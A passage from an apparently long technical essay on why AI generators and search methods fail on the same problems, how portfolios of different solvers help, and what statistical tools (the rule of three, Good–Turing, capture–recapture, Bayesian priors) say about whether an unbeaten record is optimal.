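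Suppose each method has the same mixture of easy and hard problems as before, but a different 10% is hard for each. Each generator still fails on 9.9% of problems. Two generators from different methods both fail on only 0.19%, compared with 8.1% for two from the same method. This low rate depends on the hard problems not overlapping. If even 1% of all problems are hard for both methods, ten generators, five from each method, will all fail on about 0.35% of problems, which is far more than independence predicts.

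Negative covariance may be rare in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the students' programs. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

### Overlapping text and copied outputs

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they can all pick up the same errors and omissions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gives a possible example. It tested four models on whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions, or 5.7%. Little may have been written about many of these scripts, which would leave every model with the same gaps. But mistakes in the reference database, or features that are hard to classify, would produce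 the same pattern.

Some broader evidence suggests that models with similar origins fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* used file-compression methods to estimate how differently two models generate text. With the method that relied most on text order, pairs that differed more failed together less on nine of ten benchmarks. The association was modest, and with two of the other methods it was too weak to distinguish from zero.

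Models also learn from each other through distillation, in which a company trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its abilities. Filtering the outputs with a sound verifier removes the wrong answers, but it can't add solutions that the teacher never found. If the teacher solves 900 of 1,000 practice problems, the student sees verified solutions to those 900 and none to the other 100, though it may still solve some of those 100 itself.

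Distillation is hard to measure from outside because companies rarely publish full details of their training data. Kim and colleagues found that a pair of models from Google and Writer gave almost identical wrong answers. This could be because one model learned from the other or both came from the same ancestor, but that is only a guess.

### Common ancestors and post-training

The effect of a known common ancestor is easier to see. Kim and colleagues compared a Llama model that handles images with a text-only Llama model. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which fits with the image model having been built on the text model.

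Their regression estimates how much a shared company or base architecture matters more generally. On the Hugging Face questions, when two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different base architectures both erred, they chose the same wrong answer an estimated 40% or so of the time. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 12.7% agreement. Most of the excess agreement therefore also occurs between models with no known family connection, and either tempting wrong answers or overlapping training text could explain it.

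Nogueira and colleagues found signs of both common difficulty and common training in code. For each pair of programs, they counted the tests that both failed and compared this with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. The count averaged 2.0 standard deviations above the expected number on ordinary tests and 3.4 above on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The comparison treats all the tests in each group as equally hard, so differences in difficulty could produce much of this excess, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows.

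Programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different models, by 0.36 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain that difference, because both comparisons used the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues also read some of the faulty programs and found that they often shared an underlying mistake even when they failed different tests.

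Post-training, the later stage in which companies reward a model for good answers, may make models more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a similar, older trade-off in software engineering, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may reduce the differences between programs. If two teams fix every mistake that the same tests reveal, the mistakes left in both programs are ones those tests miss.

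Rewarding different companies' models with similar automatic checks could have a similar effect. In a study by Wu and colleagues, reinforcement learning left one small model unable to find some solutions it could find before. But that result doesn't show that other companies' training removes the same solutions.

### Shared prompts, tools and problem statements

Even separate samples from one model can be less independent than they seem. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups when the model drew each answer independently. The groups appeared when every question in a run used the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. Researchers could easily mistake this effect of the set-up for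 gaps in the model's knowledge.

Ali also compared 24 models with each other. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly due to one very small model. After correcting for this preference, Ali found only a marginal remaining effect and traced it to that model and two pairs of near-duplicate models.

Changing the style of the prompt doesn't seem to make failures much more independent. Nogueira and colleagues asked for code in three ways: directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and with an instruction to find an unconventional solution. Programs written under different styles overlapped in their failures almost as much as programs written under the same style. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations.

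An unclear problem statement can also mislead several generators. Ron and colleagues found that the missile specification didn't make clear how to compare certain angles. The two possible readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different results at the task's limited precision. Some programs written by a Gemini model failed for this reason.

Tools may matter as well. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) tested five models with built-in internet search on difficult web-research questions, and all five failed on the same 57.68% of them. These shared failures were especially common on questions about plots, graphs and images. Such questions may be inherently harder, or the search tools may handle images badly, but the results don't show which.

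The generators in a record search often all use the same scoring program and the same way of writing down a candidate. Four methods stopped at the same value on the uncertainty inequality because they shared these. The same models did better with a different formulation, so neither their training nor the difficulty of the underlying problem had set the limit.

### Telling difficulty and training apart

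One way to separate the causes is to vary what generators have in common and see whether their shared failures change. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models from different families accepted nearly as many of the same false claims as pairs from the same family. Errors were less correlated across families, but this difference was not statistically clear among models of similar size.

They also checked whether their own method could be producing shared errors. They had read each model's judgments with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and two probes trained on the same examples might learn the same quirks. To test this, they retrained each pair of probes on separate halves of the data. The correlation fell by only 0.043 for one type of probe and didn't fall for the other, and the share of false claims that both models accepted didn't change.

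Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors probably concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions. This is plausible, but every model has also likely read those misconceptions. Models from different families still learn from overlapping text, so comparing families shows only the effect of what they don't share. Training two large models on text with nothing in common would be a cleaner test, but it would cost far more than retraining a probe.

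Statistical corrections for difficulty have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each question were strongly correlated (0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the influence of outliers), and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Errors in the answer key explained little of this correlation. The rest could come from similar training text or from the questions themselves.

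*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tried to remove the effect of difficulty by adjusting for the average result on each of 62 questions. Within one group of its ten models, the correlation was still 0.84 on average. This suggests that the models have something in common besides finding the same questions difficult. But an average over ten models is a crude measure of difficulty, because a question can be hard for one group of models and easy for the rest.

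Sometimes it becomes clearer why generators missed a solution once somebody finds it. Gerbicz quickly beat AlphaEvolve's record for sums and differences, which showed that a better set could be found. People also share blind spots, and for decades they overlooked the published ingredients of the faster 3SUM algorithm. Claude found that algorithm despite having learned largely from text written by people, so a generator doesn't always inherit their blind spots.

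## What a portfolio of different generators adds

A portfolio is a set of different generators or search methods run on the same problem. If the verifier is sound, a weak member can't spoil the result, because the verifier rejects its mistakes and keeps any good outputs. The member's only downside is the share of the budget it uses.

Suppose that half of all problems are algebraic and half are geometric. An algebra model solves an algebraic problem with probability 0.2 per sample and never solves a geometric one. A geometry model solves a geometric problem with probability 0.1 per sample and never solves an algebraic one. Nobody knows in advance which kind a problem is, and the budget is 20 samples per problem. If all 20 come from the algebra model, the share of problems solved is

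$$\tfrac12\left(1-0.8^{20}\right)\approx 49\%.$$

Ten samples from each model solve far more:

$$\tfrac12\left(1-0.8^{10}\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-0.9^{10}\right)\approx 77\%.$$

A thousand samples from the algebra model alone would still solve only 50% of the problems. Having both models matters much more than the exact split between them, since the best split (nine algebra samples and eleven geometry samples) solves only about half a percentage point more than ten of each.

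Mixing doesn't help when the number of samples is very small. The algebra model's fourth sample solves another 5.1% of problems, slightly more than the 5.0% that a first geometry sample would solve, so with only four samples, all four should come from the algebra model.

If the set also includes number theory problems, which neither model can solve, and the three kinds are equally common, ten samples from each model solve 51% of problems. No number of samples can raise the share above 67%.

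### Algorithm portfolios

The term "portfolio" comes from finance, where investors hold a mix of assets to reduce risk. In a randomized search, running time varies from run to run, and the risk is an extremely long run. *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) presents a general method for combining algorithms into programs that are better than any of their components.

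In *Algorithm Portfolio Design* (1997), Gomes and Selman examined when such combinations help, a subject they returned to in *Algorithm portfolios* (2001). One task in the 1997 paper was to fill a 20×20 grid with 20 symbols so that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. They used backtracking searches, which fill in one cell at a time and undo earlier choices when they get stuck, and ran each version 10,000 times. The Brelaz-S version was more likely to finish within about five backtracks, while R-Brelaz-R did better on longer runs.

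Gomes and Selman then calculated how best to divide these two versions among parallel processors. With two processors, running R-Brelaz-R on both was best. With five, replacing one or two copies with Brelaz-S lowered the average run time but slightly increased the risk. With twenty, running Brelaz-S on all of them was best, because at least one copy was likely to finish quickly. So even when neither algorithm is always better, many copies of one can beat a mixture. On grids with 20% of the cells filled in, R-Brelaz-R was better for runs of every length, so there was no reason to mix the two.

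Given enough time, each of these searches either finds a valid grid or shows that none exists, so a portfolio of them can only save time. When the members have blind spots, as the algebra and geometry models do, a portfolio can also solve problems that one member would never solve.

### The virtual best solver

Solver competitions run many programs on the same problems with a time limit. The organisers often compare the entrants with a "virtual best solver", an imaginary program that uses whichever entrant did best on each problem. *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown) traces the term to the 2009 SAT Competition. SAT is the general version of 3-SAT and allows conditions of any length.

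These results for the 2011 competition come from *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, by Xu, Hutter and colleagues. The single solvers do not include entrants that were themselves portfolios.

| Type of problem | Best single solver | Virtual best solver | Solved by no entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| From applications | 71.7% | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Specially constructed | 49.7% | 76.3% | 23.7% |
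| Random | 60.3% | 82.2% | 17.8% |

The virtual best solver takes the best entrant's result on each problem after all the entrants have run, so nobody can run it on a new problem with only a single solver's computation. But running every solver in parallel and stopping at the first answer has the same effect. CRIL, a French computing laboratory, describes ppfolio, a simple program intended to do this on one machine. Best-of-many selection does the same with generators, but keeps the output with the best verified score instead of the first answer.

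The virtual best solver is a relative standard because it depends on which solvers entered. A program that matched it on the application problems would still leave 15.3% of them unsolved, and next year's entrants might solve some of these.

The standard also tends to make variety look more valuable than it is. Suppose that a randomized solver has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Two identical copies solve 75% between them, so the second copy seems to contribute 25 percentage points. Cameron and colleagues ran randomized SAT solvers 50 times on each problem. The usual calculation, based on one run per solver, predicted that about 10% more problems would be solved than a calculation that chose the solver with the best average on each problem.

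Running all the solvers does produce those extra solutions, but they come from having more samples. Measuring the benefit of variety requires comparing the portfolio with a single generator that gets the same total number of samples.

### The ceiling on selection

Chen calls the co-failure rate $\beta$ and proves that no rule for choosing among a group's answers can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time, because when every model is wrong, any answer the rule chooses is wrong. This limit applies to voting, routers that send each question to one model, and cascades that try a cheap model first and a more expensive one if the first answer seems uncertain. A sound verifier that also accepts every correct answer reaches the limit.

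Chen measured $\beta$ with up to 67 models from 21 providers. Few questions defeated a whole group, so the 95% intervals are wide.

| Task | Models | $\beta$ | 95% interval for $\beta$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% | 94.8% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% | 95.6% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% | 92.1% |
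| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0% | 0–3% | 100% |
| Science, free answers | 18 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% | 87.3% |

The best single model answered 83.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, and perfect selection could add 11.2 percentage points. It could add 9.6 points in programming and 15.4 in multiple-choice science.

Without a verifier, those gains are hard to get. Chen tried four routers on an easier mixture of questions, and the best achieved only 9% of the possible gain, which may have been luck. One router was a language model that had read a summary of every model's strengths, and for every question it chose the model that was best overall.

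The ceiling applies to a fixed set of answers. More samples from the same models can raise it, and it doesn't apply when models build on each other's work, as the agents did when they went from 594 spheres to 604 in eleven dimensions. Perhaps none of them would have found the final arrangement alone.

### Joint failures hidden by pairwise correlations

People often judge how varied a group of models is by the average correlation between pairs of models' errors. Chen tested whether that correlation predicts $\beta$, using a standard statistical model called the single-factor Gaussian copula. In this model, each question has a difficulty that affects all the language models, and each language model adds its own random variation. A language model fails if its total passes a threshold. Chen adjusted the shared difficulty term until the predicted failures of pairs matched the real ones, then calculated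 how often the whole group should fail.

For MATH-500, the predicted rate was 2.1% and the actual rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high. The actual rate was 3.1 times the prediction for programming and 8.3 times for the harder mathematics. The last ratio is large because the models' errors were less correlated on the harder questions, which made the prediction very small. With the correlation from MATH-500, the ratio would have been 3.3. The joint failure rate, $\beta$, was lower on the harder questions even though the ratio was higher.

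The ratio also depends on group size. It is 1 for two models, because Chen fitted the prediction to pairs. In random groups drawn from the 67 models, it rose steadily as the groups grew.

This pattern would arise if every model failed the same few questions. Suppose that all models fail on 5% of questions and that each fails independently on 20% of the rest. Two models both fail on 8.8% of questions. Ten models all fail on almost exactly 5%, and so do a thousand. But a Gaussian model fitted to the pairs predicts that the shared failure rate keeps falling towards zero as more models are added.

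Wrong answers in the answer key could also make it look as if every model had failed. Chen reduced this risk for programming problems by keeping only those with a known solution that passed the tests.

### Why the answer format matters

Many models will rarely all miss the same multiple-choice question, even by guessing alone. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a given question about once in three million times. The format can also help models that don't guess, because checking four suggested answers can be much easier than producing one.

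When Chen removed the options from the science questions, the average accuracy of the 11 models tested both ways fell from 66% to 51%. The rise in $\beta$ from zero to 12.7% probably overstates the effect of the format, because the free-answer group had only 18 models, compared with 52 for multiple choice. The 12.7% also depends on the grading rule, which counted an answer as correct if most of a panel of language models accepted it. Requiring only one judge to accept would have given a $\beta$ of 3.8%, and requiring all of them would have given 24.1%.

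Manrique and colleagues also found much weaker results on Colombian law questions without answer options, where no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. The questions and scoring method were also different, so the format may explain only part of the drop.

### Judging a new member

A generator's marginal contribution is the difference between what the portfolio achieves with it and without it. This can differ greatly from how well the generator does alone.

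Suppose we add a third model to the portfolio of algebra and geometry models, with ten samples from each model and the three kinds of problem equally common. One candidate is a better algebra model, which solves algebra problems with probability 0.3 per sample and nothing else. Another is a poor number theory model, which solves number theory problems with probability 0.02 per sample and nothing else. Averaged over all problems, the better algebra model is 15 times as likely to succeed on a single sample. But ten samples from it add only 3.5 percentage points to the share of problems the portfolio solves, while ten from the number theory model add 6.1. If every model gets a thousand samples, the number theory model adds 33 points and the better algebra model adds almost nothing.

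Xu and colleagues found the same pattern among SAT solvers. The solvers that added most to a portfolio were often not the best overall. In the 2007 competition, a solver called TTS solved only 39 problems, compared with 72 for the well-known solver MiniSat. But 12 of the 39 were problems that no other entrant solved, and TTS finished ahead of MiniSat under a scoring system that rewarded solving such problems.

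In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment and built up a group by repeatedly adding the model that correctly answered the most questions the group had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 34.2% correctly. Adding MiniMax M2.7 raised the share that at least one model answered correctly to 45.3%, and adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 50.7%, although these two ranked only fifth and sixth on the 1,586 questions based on treatment guidelines. The other six models together brought the total to 57.9%.

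Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that more models from the same families can't answer the remaining 42.1%, since each model had only one attempt and the grading was strict. For 419 of the questions, the reference answer was the treatment that doctors had given in a published case, and such cases tend to be unusual. All nine models missed 66.4% of those questions, compared with 35.7% of the guideline questions.

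Marginal contribution can also undervalue a generator that has a near-copy in the group. If two solvers can solve the same 30 problems and no other solver can, removing just one of them leaves all 30 solvable, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. In *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues use a measure from game theory that averages a solver's contribution over every order in which solvers could be added to the group. It credits each of the two solvers with 15 problems.

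In a search for a record, a new generator's contribution to the portfolio is how far it raises the best verified score. If the record is 96, a generator that always scores between 90 and 95 adds nothing, while one that usually scores 40 but once scores 105 adds 9 points.

### Exact solvers, specialised searches and people

Two solvers from the random section of the 2011 SAT competition show how much a different kind of method can add. Sparrow, a local search, solved 362 problems by finding values that satisfy all the conditions, but it can't prove that no such values exist. MPhaseSAT_M searches systematically and can do both. It found valid values for 255 problems and proved that none existed for another 104, for a total of 359. Sparrow can't solve those 104, so together the two solved at least 466 problems.

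The systematic solver also produced 104 proofs, so adding an exact solver to a portfolio of language models may give an upper bound on the score as well as better candidates.

On the application problems, by contrast, most solvers were built much like MiniSat, and their running times were closely correlated. Adding another language model may be like adding another of these solvers if it learned from much the same text and gets the same prompt. General-purpose optimisation solvers, flip-graph searches and a person with a better formula all improved on AI-found records. Each searched in a different way, so there is good reason to expect them to add more than another language model would.

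However, this isn't guaranteed. Exact solvers need a precise formulation and can become too slow to use on large problems, and a specialised search may work on only one type of problem. People are expensive and have their own blind spots.

### One strong model sampled many times

There is a good case for drawing every sample from the best available model. If it can solve everything the others can, and does so more often per sample, it is a better use of each sample than any other model. When all the problems are algebraic, 20 samples from the algebra model solve 98.8% of them, while the portfolio's ten samples from that model solve 89.3%. One model is also simpler to run, and a strong model may have a larger reachable set than several weaker ones combined.

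Chen compared the two approaches without a verifier, by combining several answers to each question into one. Some groups of answers came from different models of similar accuracy, and others were repeated samples from the best model. With three answers per question, the mixed groups scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average and did better in all 60 random divisions of the data. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from the same model. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

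A mixture of equally good models has a modest advantage, which a large difference in quality could easily outweigh. With a verifier, it is reasonable to start with the strongest model and move some of the budget to a different kind of generator as improvements become rare. The strongest model may miss solutions that the others would find, and its results on solved problems don't show what it will miss on an unsolved one.

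A successful portfolio shrinks the blind-spot gap, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing the optimum. Suppose the true optimum is 120, and a model that can reach at most 98 has found an output scoring 96. Adding a specialised search that can reach 110 reduces the blind-spot gap from 22 points to 10. If that search then finds an output scoring 107, the best score in the log rises by 11 points, but it would rise by the same amount if the optimum were 107 or 500.

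## What repeated failure to improve shows

Suppose a search has a best score of 96 and then draws 1,000 more samples without beating it. This suggests that the generator rarely, if ever, produces anything better. It may also be evidence that nothing better exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a better output if there was one.

### The rule of three

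If each independent sample has a probability $p$ of beating the record, the chance that $n$ samples all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

So after $n$ failures, $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because a higher $p$ would produce a run of failures this long less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 samples, the limit is 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

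The limit applies to a single sample, so a second batch can still have a good chance of success. If $p$ is just under 0.3%, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of another 1,000 samples beats the record.

The rule also limits only how often the generator improves on the record, not how large an improvement could be. If a model produces an output scoring 120 once in 10,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 samples won't include it. An output that the model can't produce at all adds nothing to $p$, however good it is. (Estimating the size of possible improvements takes a model of how the highest scores are distributed.)

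The generator must also stay the same. A new method can lead to more improvements when a search seems to be running out of them, as happened with integer multiplication.

### A place in the top fraction

The same formula shows that the best of $n$ samples is, with 95% confidence, in the top $3/n$ of everything the generator produces. Ordinal optimisation is an approach with a similarly modest goal. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) describes it as suited to problems where there is little hope of finding the optimum. Its simplest form is to sample many candidates at random and pick the best, which is very likely to give an acceptable solution.

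Drawing 299 samples is enough for a 95% chance that the best one is in the top 1%. That number is the same whether there are a million possible outputs or $10^{370}$, which makes the method attractive for very large problems.

But an output in the top 1% of a generator's samples can still be far from optimal. If only one sample in 500 is valid, the top 0.3% contains every valid output, including the worst. And if a model's outputs never score above 98 while the true optimum is 120, even an output in its top 0.3% is at least 22 points short.

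### Why improvements become rare

Records become rarer in any search that keeps sampling from the same generator. De Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, studies this for a standard method of sorting data into groups, which people usually run many times from random starting points. Each of the first $r$ runs is equally likely to be the best, so run $r$ beats all the earlier ones with probability at most $1/r$. The average number of improvements in $r$ runs, counting the first run as one, is therefore at most

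$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1r.$$

This is about 7.5 for a thousand runs and 14.4 for a million. De Amorim also proves that after $r$ runs, the expected number of further improvements doesn't reach one until the total number of runs exceeds $2.718r$. After a million runs, reaching that point takes at least 1.7 million more.

The argument works for any distribution of scores, even one with no maximum. Longer and longer waits between records are therefore normal in this kind of search and are poor evidence that the search is close to the optimum.

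De Amorim's stopping rule uses the $1/r$ limit together with two other estimates. In tests on 34 data sets, with a tolerance of 5%, it typically stopped after 32 runs with a result within about 0.002% of the best one observed. On 14 of the data sets, it continued until it reached the $1/r$ limit at 40 runs. The rule seems useful for saving computing time, but its results were compared with the best ones observed, which may not have been optimal.

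### Good–Turing estimates

When a generator often repeats itself, the repeats give some idea of what it hasn't produced yet. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample will be new is

$$\frac{\text{number of distinct outputs seen exactly once}}{\text{number of samples}}.$$

If 20 outputs have appeared exactly once in 1,000 samples, the estimated chance that the next output will be new is 2%. An improvement has to be a new output, so the chance of an improvement can't be higher than the chance of a new output. The method works badly for long proofs unless someone groups equivalent ones together, because otherwise nearly every proof is unique and the estimate is close to 100%.

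In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied such estimates to fuzzers, which are programs that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs. He borrowed the method from ecologists, who use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has exposed an error, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one.

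Böhme tested the approach on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate with more inputs, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly from earlier results. But his hypothesis is only about what remains undiscovered within the fuzzer's own search space. Similarly, a Good–Turing estimate for a language model covers only the outputs the model can reach.

Stopping rules based on such estimates can fail even on small problems. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) considers a crystal with six stable positions for an extra atom. If $n$ random searches have found $k$ positions, a standard formula estimates the total as

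$$\frac{k(n-1)}{n-k-2}.$$

A typical rule is to stop when this estimate is within 0.5 of $k$. With five positions found, the rule is met after 67 searches, although the sixth is still missing. It would have stopped a third of the random searches before they found all six.

### How many theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a refined Good–Turing method to estimate how many theorems language models can name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. GPT-4o named 702 of an estimated 1,189 theorems it could name. GPT-3.5 named more, 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064, because fewer of its theorems were rare.

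The estimates predict what would appear in 100 times as many further answers. Let $n_1$ be the number of theorems seen once, $n_2$ the number seen twice, and so on. For one more batch of the same size, the basic formula predicts $n_1-n_2+n_3-\dots$ new theorems. For 100 more batches, it predicts

$$100\,n_1-10{,}000\,n_2+1{,}000{,}000\,n_3-\dots$$

Small errors in the counts then produce enormous errors in the prediction, so Li and colleagues used a version that shrinks the later terms. When they tested it by hiding part of the data, its predictions were accurate for up to three times as many further answers as the visible part contained, which is encouraging but far short of 100 times.

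Clearer instructions and requests for more theorems at once raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, so the estimate depends partly on the prompt. The method also can't count undiscovered theorems, because the databases wouldn't contain them and the check would reject them.

### Bayes' rule and shared blind spots

None of these methods gives the probability that a better output exists. Calculating that probability requires a prior (a probability chosen before seeing the results) and Bayes' rule to update it.

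*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues for using real prior knowledge when an event hasn't happened yet, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting estimates. After 1,000 failures, one common neutral prior puts the next sample's chance of success at 0.1% and another puts it at 0.05%. Both priors assume that success is possible, so under either one, no number of failures could lead to the conclusion that the record is optimal.

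Suppose instead that a better output exists with prior probability 0.5, and that each generator would find it with probability 0.5. If no better output exists, every generator fails. After five independent failures, the probability that a better output exists is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.5^5}{0.5\times 0.5^5+0.5\times 1}\approx 3\%.$$

Now add a 30% chance that all the generators share a blind spot that hides the better output. If a better output exists, the chance that all five miss it is no longer 3% but

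$$0.3+0.7\times 0.5^5\approx 32\%.$$

Five failures then lower the probability that a better output exists only to 24%. The table shows this probability for different numbers of failures.

| Failures | No shared blind spot | 5% chance of one | 30% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 34% | 39% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 7.4% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 23% |
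| Limit | 0% | 4.8% | 23% |

In the last column, the probability never falls below $0.3/1.3$, or about 23%, however many more failures there are. Generators with a shared blind spot fail every time, just as they would if the record were optimal, so we can't tell the two cases apart from more failures.

A failure by a generator without that blind spot is stronger evidence that no better output exists. Suppose a sixth generator works differently and would find a better output half the time if one exists, whether or not the first five share a blind spot. If it fails too, the probability that a better output exists drops from 24% to 14%. A sixth failure from the original group would lower it by less than one percentage point.

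Unanimous evidence can get weaker as more of it accumulates. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give the example of a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect has a 50% prior probability of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring that probability to 95%. After some point, each extra witness who agrees lowers it, because fair line-ups rarely produce such complete agreement.

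As failed searches accumulate, the probability that a better output exists levels off instead of rising again. When a record is optimal, every search fails to beat it, so a long run of failures isn't suspicious in itself.

### Measuring shared failures on known flaws

The 30% in the example is only an assumption, but tests with known answers can show how large the effect is for a particular task. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 real code changes that had each introduced a known security flaw. Individual models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, whereas the expected number would have been about 0.05 if they had failed independently at those rates.

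Suppose a similar code change has a 50% prior probability of containing a flaw of this kind, and all eight models fail to find one. If the models' failures were independent, the probability of a flaw would fall to about 0.02%. With the actual joint failure rate of 8.7%, it falls only to about 8%.

Yang and colleagues can't say how much of this joint failure comes from difficult flaws, strict grading or shared training data. Some of it depended on the program the models ran in. When Claude Opus 5.5 ran in a different program, designed for security reviews, it found six of the 22 missed flaws it had the chance to review.

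*PROBE* (2026) shows that after one model has repeatedly failed to find a bug, a second model's failure can add little evidence that there is none. Other models found only 5% of the known bugs that nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had all missed, compared with 87% of those that all nine runs had found. Choosing bugs at random within each category would have given between 12% and 17%.

### Capture–recapture

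When a problem has many solutions, the overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how many solutions both missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish and birds. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to searches for research papers.

Suppose that one generator finds 40 distinct solutions and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second generator found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all solutions, its 30 must be 60% of the total, which is therefore

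$$\frac{40\times 30}{24}=50.$$

The two generators found 46 different solutions between them, which leaves 4 unseen. Webster and Kemp's more careful formula gives an average of about 5 unseen, with a standard deviation of 3.4.

This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that all solutions are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 solutions, and the first generator finds 40 while the second finds 30. If they work independently, they will have about 12 in common, and the formula will correctly give 100. But if the same solutions are easy for both generators, they might have 24 in common. The formula then gives 50, which leaves 4 unseen, when 54 actually are.

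The security flaws are a real example. GPT-6 sol found 202 of them and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. The formula estimates a total of about 208, about two more than the 206 they found between them. There were actually 265, so they missed 59. The two models come from the same company and used the same tools, so this may be an unusually bad case.

Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. If one generator is good at algebraic solutions and the other at geometric ones, they will find few of the same solutions.

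Two searches aren't enough to show whether they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three data sources. It warns that hospital records and disease registers probably depend on each other, because the same doctors often report to both. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* used three rounds of contact and a statistical model that allows for dependence between pairs of rounds.

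A third search helps, but it can't rule out solutions that all three would struggle to find. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst when some items are much harder to find than the rest. Both searchers may then miss nearly all of those items and wrongly conclude that their search was almost complete. The method also estimates only how many solutions are missing, not whether any would beat the record.

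### Long-standing records

An old record may or may not be optimal. The record for touching spheres in eleven dimensions was beaten after about 40 years, while the old sorting networks for 11 and 12 inputs turned out to be optimal.

The number of serious attempts and each attempt's chance of success matter more than the number of years. In the Bayesian example, five independent failures lower the probability that a better output exists from 50% to 3% if each attempt had a 50% chance of finding it, but only to 49% if each had a 1% chance.

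One way to judge whether a search would find an improvement if one existed is to run it on similar problems with proved optima. If a search reliably finds the best arrangement of 240 spheres in eight dimensions, its failure to beat a record in twelve dimensions is stronger evidence that the record is optimal than the failure of a search that gets stuck at 200. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because the twelve-dimensional problem may be hard in ways the eight-dimensional one isn't.

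A record is also better evidence of optimality if people have tried to beat it with different methods and formulations, and if searches from unrelated starting points keep reaching the same best output. If each search stops at a different score below the record, they probably haven't found everything they could reach. But searches can also agree because they share a restriction, as they did on the uncertainty inequality.

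A reputation for being optimal can discourage people from trying to improve a result, which makes the lack of improvement weaker evidence that it is optimal. The failed attempts may also be less varied than they seem, as they were for 3SUM.

People seldom publish failed searches, so it is usually hard to know how many attempts a record has survived. An old record may have survived hundreds of unreported attempts, or it may be old only because nobody has tried to beat it.

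## Estimating the best reachable score with extreme value theory

The rule of three doesn't show how large an improvement could be. To estimate that, statisticians use extreme value theory, which describes the largest or smallest values in samples. They can sometimes use the pattern of a generator's high scores to estimate the endpoint, the highest value that a probability distribution can produce. The endpoint assumes unlimited sampling, while the reachable set depends on the budget, so the endpoint may be slightly above the best reachable score. The estimate doesn't cover anything in the generator's blind spot.

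Suppose a generator's best score is 90 on average after 100 samples, 94 after 200 and 96 after 400. The first doubling gains 4 points and the second gains 2. If every further doubling gains half as much as the one before, the remaining gains are

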